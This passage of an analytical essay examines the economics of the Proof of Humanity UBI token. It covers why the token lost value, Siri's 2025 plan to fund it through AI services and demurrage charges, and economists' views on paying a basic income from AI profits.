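For the token to pay $250 a month, the middle of Siri's range, each recipient's 720 monthly tokens must sell for about 35 cents each. Twenty thousand recipients get 14.4 million new tokens a month. If they sell them all, buyers must spend $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. Paying everyone on Earth the same amount would cost about $24 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world's output.

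The same sum shows what sets the income. Let *N* be the number of recipients, *p* the price of a token and *D* the dollars that buyers spend in a month. If recipients sell everything they get and nobody else sells, then

720 × *N* × *p* = *D*,

so each person's income, 720 × *p*, equals *D*/*N*. The rate of issue cancels out. If the contract issued ten tokens an hour or a tenth of a token, the price would adjust and each person would still get an equal share of whatever the buyers spent. The software decides how to divide the money, but it can't bring any in.

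In practice, some recipients hold their tokens, which temporarily reduces the purchases needed. But they are usually waiting to sell at a better price, so this only delays the problem.

The token can provide a lasting income only if some people are willing to hold it while new issues dilute it. In a scheme worked out on the forum, the project would issue a small, constant percentage of the supply each year and divide it equally. Holders would lose that percentage of their tokens' value, and the recipients would gain it. One member noted that a 10% fall in the value of your tokens costs you the same as a 10% tax on them. Unlike taxpayers, however, holders could leave at any time by selling. Another member calculated an issuance schedule that settled at 2.28% a year. At that rate, paying 20,000 people $250 a month requires tokens worth about $2.6 billion, or about $130,000 per recipient.

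### The search for buyers

In 2018, three years before the launch, the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures had warned in *An Overview of Blockchain-Based Universal Basic Income Projects* that new currencies are "initially worthless until someone accepts them". Each project therefore had to build a small economy, with merchants who took the token, reasons to spend it and people willing to exchange it for ordinary money. The firm was friendly to these projects and thought Democracy Earth's planned vote token had an advantage, because people who wanted political influence might buy it. It added that organisations could limit everyone to one vote per issue, in which case nobody would gain by buying more.

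Proof of Humanity gave registered people their votes separately at launch, so nobody needed UBI tokens to vote. This was better for democracy, but it removed the one source of demand for the token that USV had found promising.

Members soon criticised the design. A post in *Tokenomics for UBI* called it "a race to a 0 valuation" because neither founding organisation had any reason to buy tokens and more people were joining every few days. Another member wrote that nobody can create value out of nothing and hand it out, and that the project's many Argentines should know what happens when a government prints money to pay for its spending. Some wanted to stop the drip of tokens until the project found a better model.

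In July 2021, the member who opened the thread *$UBI issuance rate* said the token's price would keep falling unless investors put in more than recipients took out. The proposed remedy was to issue fewer tokens over time, which would give investors a reason to expect the price to rise. For example, each person could receive one token an hour until the registry reached 100,000 people, then one a day, and finally one a month. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger joined a workshop on the options.

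Clément Lesaege, a co-founder of Kleros, opposed cutting the rate of issue. In *Tokenomics for UBI* he argued that Bitcoin's early users had taken most of the coins, which left latecomers with little reason to adopt it. UBI had chosen a hard start in return for an easier finish. He wanted to focus on creating more value for the token, "not on changing the split of cake" between early and late members. He was right that a lower rate of issue would mainly favour early members. But he also expected the price to stay fairly stable, and by August 2026 the token had lost 99.8% of its September 2021 value.

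Members suggested several uses for the token. The owner of a car rental network offered to accept it. Another member suggested that a guest house could charge $90 in UBI for a $100 room, because card companies took 3 to 15% of each payment. The guest house would save the same fees with any cheap digital currency, including Dai, which doesn't lose its value overnight. A third member announced Posta, a social network for verified humans where each "like" cost some UBI and burned half of it. Nine months later Jaza still found "zero demand" for the token, because there was nothing useful to do with it.

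*Endowment model to support UBI*, a proposal on the same forum, proposed raising money from donors instead. A contract would invest their gifts and use all the earnings to buy and burn UBI tokens. This is more credible than most of the other plans because it is clear who would pay. But at a return of 5% a year, buying $5 million of tokens a month would take an endowment of $1.2 billion, or $60,000 for each of 20,000 recipients. Some of the benefit would also go to speculators and the project's own treasury, because burning tokens raises the price for everyone who holds them. Donors who want to support verified people could send them the earnings in Dai instead.

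### Siri's replies

Siri acknowledged that the token needed demand. In September 2021 he said the challenge was to make UBI valuable and keep it valuable, and that the team was considering several mechanisms. He pointed to the pools, the vaults and cheaper transactions. A year later, at Devcon, he promised a second version of the token with "regenerative economics".

Lower fees would help people join. One forum member supported somebody in Madagascar who had a master's degree and earned €95 a month. Registering could then tie up as much as €700, more than seven months of that salary. But the people lower fees would bring in are those who most need to sell at once. Each of them adds to *N* in the sum above without adding to *D*, so lower fees would spread the same money over more people.

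In his spring 2021 interview, Siri also said that crypto was creating enormous wealth and that people in crypto would sooner or later have to discuss how to distribute it. This is the best hint in his early remarks about who might pay. Buterin's $200,000 was such a transfer, but split directly among 20,000 people, it would have come to $10 each. Siri did not propose a regular source of demand for the token until 2025, when he suggested AI services that accept it.

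### Equal money and a basic income

Economists have mostly ignored the token. El Cronista's launch article quoted Rubén Lo Vuolo, an Argentine economist who specialises in basic income, but his remarks came from an earlier interview and concerned basic income in general. Most criticism of the token itself came from its users.

The most useful academic work is about the general idea. In *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society*, Ford (2018) proposed a currency that gives each verified person an equal stake, and distinguished it from a basic income paid in an existing currency. A government that pays in dollars must decide how much to pay and where to find the money, which Ford called two of the most problematic questions about the policy. An issuer of equal money can always make the payment, but cannot decide what it will buy. *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic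 Time-based Cryptocurrency* (2020) describes such an income as floating to a single global value. An attraction of this is that the income would go further in poor countries than in rich ones. The paper forecast that its coin would gain slowly against the dollar, assuming the size and spending habits of its community stayed fairly stable. The UBI token had no such stability and had different issuance rules, so its fall doesn't refute that forecast.

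Santens thought the distinction mattered little. He argued that UBI tokens were a basic income because people could exchange them, just as an American paid in Canadian dollars could exchange those. But Canadian dollars always have buyers, because Canadians need them for wages, rent and taxes. Santens also suggested that supporters sell their UBI tokens and donate the proceeds to a campaign for a national basic income in the United States, which may have been the better use of the money but meant more selling.

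The payment's floating value is a particular problem for Siri's larger argument. In spring 2021 he presented the token as a "safety net for everyone" in a century when AI and robots would take over both manual and office jobs. If many people lost their jobs at once, those who had saved their tokens would have to sell them, and small investors who had lost their wages would stop buying. The payment would lose value when people needed it most, unless those who profited from the automation bought the tokens.

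## The 2025 proposal to support the token with AI services

Siri proposed to address the shortage of buyers by making the token a way to pay for AI. People would have to buy UBI tokens to use certain AI services. In one version of the plan, the companies selling those services would also give back part of what they earned, so the AI industry would help replace the wages people lost to AI.

Siri set out this proposal in both versions of *A Minimalist Framework for Equitable UBI*. One is dated March 2025 and is in Democracy Earth's ubi.eth project on GitHub. The other, the ubi.agent paper, is undated. It was online by April 2026 and cites nothing published after 2020, so it is unclear which version came first. In the March 2025 version, Siri wanted AI services that accept only UBI tokens, while in the ubi.agent paper he also wanted a percentage of the providers' revenue.

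There is no sign that anyone built either system. The ubi.eth project has five saved changes and no software release. The ubi.agent project has 7,893 saved changes, but probably because Siri started from an existing open-source framework for AI agents. The March 2025 paper contains a short contract for registering and paying AI services, but the code uses two kinds of log entry that it never defines, so it would not run as printed. A programmer could fix this in a minute, but it suggests that nobody had run the code. The paper also names no AI company that had agreed to take part.

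Work on the 2021 token had stopped by then. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded in April 2025 that the token's code had last changed on 31 May 2022. Siri has since lent his name to SAIRI, an AI agent with its own token. According to the promotional text in DEX Screener's *SAIRI*, the agent trades cryptocurrency and is funded by fees. The text lists "UBI systems" among Siri's past work but contains no promise of payments to anyone.

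### How the loop would work

In the ubi.agent paper, verified people receive tokens continuously, for example one a minute, and spend them on writing assistance, translation, image generation, data analysis or advice on health and law. Providers set their own prices in tokens and return "a portion of their revenue" to the pool that pays the income. Siri calls this a flywheel because more use of AI brings more money into the pool, and more income brings more customers to the AI companies.

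| Step | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software issues tokens to verified people | Recipients | Existing holders, through dilution |
| Recipients pay for AI in tokens | Recipients | Providers, until they find someone to buy the tokens |
| Other customers buy tokens to pay for AI | People selling tokens | The customers, who pay fees and take an extra step |
| Providers return part of their revenue | Recipients | Providers, or their customers if prices rise |

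New money enters only at the third step, when outside customers pay dollars for tokens. Suppose these customers spend $100 a month and providers return 10%, so the pool receives $10. If the recipients spend all of it on AI, providers return another $1, then 10 cents, and so on, for a total of $11.11. The flywheel therefore adds about a ninth to the original $10.

Over the month, the providers deliver $111.11 worth of services. They keep 90% of the tokens, worth $100, and can sell these to the next month's customers, so in effect they have given away $11.11 of services. This is a 10% levy on AI sales. It could be a reasonable way to fund an income, but providers could pay it in dollars without any token.

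The example also includes no buyers for the newly issued tokens. The next month's customers need $100 worth, and the providers already have that much to sell, so any new tokens the software issues push the price down.

### If providers sell, or customers prefer dollars

In March 2025 Siri argued that recipients are less likely to sell their tokens if they can spend them directly on AI services. That is true, but AI companies pay for chips, electricity and staff in ordinary money, so most of them would immediately sell the tokens they received, leaving the token's market no better off.

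The ubi.agent paper cites an essay that explains the problem, Vitalik Buterin's *On Medium-of-Exchange Token Valuations* (2017). The total value of a token used only for payments is roughly

daily spending × average number of days people hold the token.

If customers spend $1 million a day in tokens and everyone holds the tokens for 30 days, the tokens must be worth $30 million in all. If customers buy them just before paying and providers sell them ten minutes later, $7,000 worth is enough. The token could therefore be nearly worthless even if customers spent heavily on AI services.

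Siri's March 2025 design would force AI providers to sell their tokens quickly, because anything above a cap of 50,000 tokens per account goes to a pool shared by all participants. At one cent a token, an AI company would reach the cap after selling $500 of services. The paper makes no exception for businesses, or for the exchange pools where people would buy and sell the token. Those exchange pools may have held well over a million tokens in 2021.

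Customers also have reasons to avoid the token. A provider that gives up 10% of its revenue must accept a lower margin or charge more than a competitor that takes dollars. Each transfer carries a 1% fee, which adds up to about 3% when a customer buys tokens and pays the provider, who then sells them. If customers with dollars go elsewhere, only recipients are left, and providers would be serving them in return for tokens that nobody wants to buy.

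In March 2025, Siri proposed supporting the token by making some AI services available only to people who paid with it. The members' organisation could develop or license its own AI models, existing companies could offer premium versions only to people paying in UBI tokens, and verified people could sell AI-assisted work to each other. An established company that did this would turn away customers ready to pay in dollars. A members' organisation would have no such customers to lose, but it would need money to build models that compete with the leading ones, and the paper doesn't say where that money would come from.

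He also pointed out that OpenAI had created huge demand for its own credits, but people buy those credits to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI issues the credits itself, prices them in dollars and keeps the money. It would have much less reason to accept credits that someone else's software gives away every hour.

The loop could still give recipients useful AI services. A provider with idle computers could accept tokens at little cost, much as an airline fills empty seats with passengers who pay in air miles. Siri argues that this would narrow the gap between people who can afford AI and those who can't. The aim is worthwhile, but the leading chatbots already have free versions, and people who have lost their jobs need money for rent and food before they need premium software.

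In the ubi.agent paper, Siri also proposes "prompt contracts", agreements in ordinary language that AI models would interpret and enforce. One use he lists is "automating conditional distributions", which fits poorly with a basic income because a basic income by definition has no conditions.

### How much a share of AI revenue would pay

Siri does not say how large the providers' share should be, so any estimate must assume one. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Each of those users would receive about $4 a year if OpenAI shared 10% of that revenue equally among them, and about $42 if it shared all of it.

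Paying 1.2 billion people $250 a month, the middle of Siri's 2021 target range, would cost $3.6 trillion a year, or 72 times OpenAI's revenue. AI companies would have to take in $36 trillion a year, about 30% of the world's output, for a 10% share to cover that.

One willing company could, however, pay for a trial with 20,000 people. Paying them that much would cost $60 million a year, or 0.12% of OpenAI's current revenue. A trial of that size would still fall far short of Siri's proposal, which promises the income to everyone.

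AI revenue may grow enormously, but it will reflect only part of what AI is worth. If a bank replaces a thousand clerks with a cheap model, most of the gain goes to the bank's owners and customers, and a share of the AI company's fee includes none of that. A government could tax the bank's profits as well.

### Charges on holding and moving tokens

Most of the March 2025 paper is about preventing a few people from accumulating the tokens. Its main tool is demurrage, a charge on holding money. The idea goes back to Silvio Gesell, a German merchant who began writing about it in Buenos Aires in the 1890s. In 1932 the Austrian town of Wörgl issued notes that lost 1% of their value a month unless the holder bought a stamp. The notes circulated quickly, partly because the town accepted them for taxes.

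Siri's charge depends on how a person's balance compares with the average. If *r* is the balance divided by the average balance, the monthly rate is

0.1% when *r* is 1 or less,

0.1% + 0.5% × √*r* when *r* is above 1, up to a maximum of 1%.

This formula makes the rate jump at the average balance, although Siri promises a curve with "no sharp cliffs". If the average is 5,000 tokens, a person with exactly 5,000 loses 5 tokens a month, and a person with 5,001 loses 30. The rate then rises to 1% at 3.24 times the average and stops there, so someone with four times the average pays the same rate as someone with forty times. Replacing √*r* with √*r* − 1 would remove the jump and let the rate keep rising until 7.84 times the average.

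The ubi.agent paper applies demurrage to tokens left unused for a long time but gives no formula for it. Spending the tokens "resets the demurrage clock", so two friends could reset it by sending each other their savings. Transfer fees would rise with the size of the transaction, which would give people a reason to split a large payment into many small ones.

The 1% transfer fee in the March 2025 design goes into a pool that all participants share equally. Siri expects critics to call the fee a burden on poor people who make many small payments. He replies that they would get back more than they pay, which is true of anyone whose transfers total less than the average. But because the pool can pay out only what people put in, transfers would have to average $25,000 a month per person for the fee to bring each person $250 a month.

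Siri also says demurrage helps control the token's supply, and expects it eventually to match the number of new tokens. It can't do that, because the charge goes back to participants through the same kind of pool and no tokens disappear. Even if the software burned the tokens it collected, it wouldn't remove enough, because an account at the 50,000-token cap would lose at most 500 tokens a month, while the system issues a monthly average of at least 720 per person.

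The payment also varies with the recipient's token balance. People with small balances get the bonus, while those with very large ones have their payment cut by almost half. Siri acknowledges the objection that a basic income should be equal for all, and answers that it need only be universal "in terms of who receives it". His rule is a weak kind of means test because it counts only tokens. A millionaire who keeps everything in dollars would have a balance of zero and collect the full bonus.

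### Why anyone would keep the token

In the March 2025 paper, Siri follows most of his proposals with objections he expects from critics. One objection to demurrage is capital flight, because people may exchange the token for something that carries no charge if holding it is expensive. He replies that 0.1% a month is negligible for an ordinary user, that only large holders pay much more, and that the guaranteed income makes up for the small cost.

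The first reply is fair for people with little to lose, but the token needs large holders to keep its price up, and large holders have the most reason to leave. The second reply doesn't work, because recipients get their income whether or not they keep any tokens, and under Siri's rules they get more of it if they sell everything.

Siri simulated the design and reported that it greatly reduced inequality. With 5% of users holding 95% of the tokens at the start, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality, fell from 0.88 to 0.32 in five years. An equal payment to everybody dilutes old fortunes even without demurrage, and Siri reports no simulation without demurrage for comparison. He also notes that within 30 months nobody held more than 5% of the supply. But in a population of 1,000, the setting in his sample code, the richest 50 people would have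 started with an average of 1.9% each, so this may have been true from the first day.

More importantly, the simulated users had no other currency to switch to. Siri calls this concern "legitimate" and relies on AI services and a vault to support the price.

The vault would invest deposits of ether, spend 80% of the interest on buying and burning UBI tokens, and keep the rest as a reserve. Depositors could withdraw their original ether at any time. Siri is right that this isn't a Ponzi scheme, since it doesn't pay old depositors with new deposits. But depositors would receive none of the interest, whereas those in 2021 kept half. Siri writes that they would gain from a rising token price, but this is true only if they also own UBI tokens, and anyone who owns the tokens would gain just as much without making a deposit.

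He adds that people had locked over 1,000 ether in the earlier vaults and that the token had shown "remarkable resilience" in market downturns. But the token's price fell by 97% between October 2021 and April 2022. At a yield of 3% and ether's October 2021 price of about $4,000, a 1,000-ether vault would spend $96,000 a year on tokens, or $4.80 for each of 20,000 people.

### Economists on sharing the gains from AI

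No economist seems to have reviewed either paper. Several have discussed the wider idea of using AI's profits to fund a basic income, mostly through governments.

Nouriel Roubini, who was among the first to predict the 2008 financial crash, thinks a universal basic income is coming. In a July 2026 television interview, reported in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026), he predicted that AI and robots would replace a large part of the workforce within 20 to 25 years. He expects economic growth to reach 6% a year by 2040 and 10% by 2050. He said the government could then tax the winners and pay everyone an income, or take over part of the big technology firms, an option he called "some form of socialism".

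An economy growing 10% a year would double in size about every seven years, which would make a generous basic income much easier to afford. No rich country has sustained growth close to that, so this argument is about a possible future rather than the next few years. But even at ordinary growth rates, Roubini's plan has an advantage over Siri's, because a government doesn't need consent to tax everyone who profits from AI.

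Ma writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, and that Sam Altman's proposal would have other AI companies do the same. A stake brings in money only when the company pays dividends or the government sells shares, so it would not help people who lose their jobs before then. Altman was "kind of excited" about a basic income in the podcast quoted in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, but Ma reports that he has since backed away from guaranteed payments.

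White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, argues that a basic income would also require addressing who owns the technology companies and how governments regulate them. White lectures on culture and media at King's College London and has written a book in favour of a basic income. Musicians on streaming services illustrate his concern. They divide a pot of revenue according to their number of streams, so AI-generated songs that attract streams reduce what everyone else receives. A basic income would help those musicians but wouldn't change how the revenue is divided. Siri's network would also leave ownership unchanged and would depend on the owners to contribute a share voluntarily.

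Nancy Folbre, an economist interviewed in PERI's *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing*, doubts that they would give up much. She sees enormous obstacles to a fully progressive basic income while capital has so much more power than labour. AI may worsen this imbalance, since workers whom employers no longer need can't win concessions by striking.

In *Universal basic income as a new social contract*, written for the London School of Economics, Almeida and Ponce Bertello (2025) call a basic income promising but say that it depends on sustainable funding, investment in education and attention to its social and psychological effects. Korinek (2022) says that if machines made human labour redundant, people with a basic income could still work for structure, purpose and meaning. The state might encourage this if work also strengthened social ties or political stability, but he suspects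 that in the long run society would do better to provide those benefits in other ways.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, would rather pay only people whose incomes fall below a certain level and have governments promote well-paid jobs. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (2019), he estimated that giving everyone $1,000 a month would cost the United States about $4 trillion a year, close to the whole federal budget at the time. Payments based on income would cost far less, but Siri's network could not make them, because its registry would show that someone is a unique person but not what they earn.

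These proposals are hardest to carry out in countries that use AI but don't own the companies that make it. In *“Estados fragmentados”. Soberanía digital y la gobernabilidad del futuro*, published in the Argentine newspaper Los Andes in August 2026, Gutiérrez argued that AI makes states on the periphery of the world economy more fragile and that a basic income is not a realistic answer for them. He called on Latin American countries to confront the global technology monopoly together. A month earlier, Poli Gonzalvo (2026) was more hopeful in *IA y renta básica universal*, writing in La Nación that the world of a possible utopia is already here.

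Gutiérrez has identified a real problem. Argentina can tax what its residents spend on foreign AI, but most of the profits arise in the United States, and an American basic income would go to Americans. Siri's network would at least pay an Argentine from an American's subscription, which no national scheme is likely to do. But unlike the Argentine state, the network could not compel anyone to pay, and an AI company could leave it at any time.
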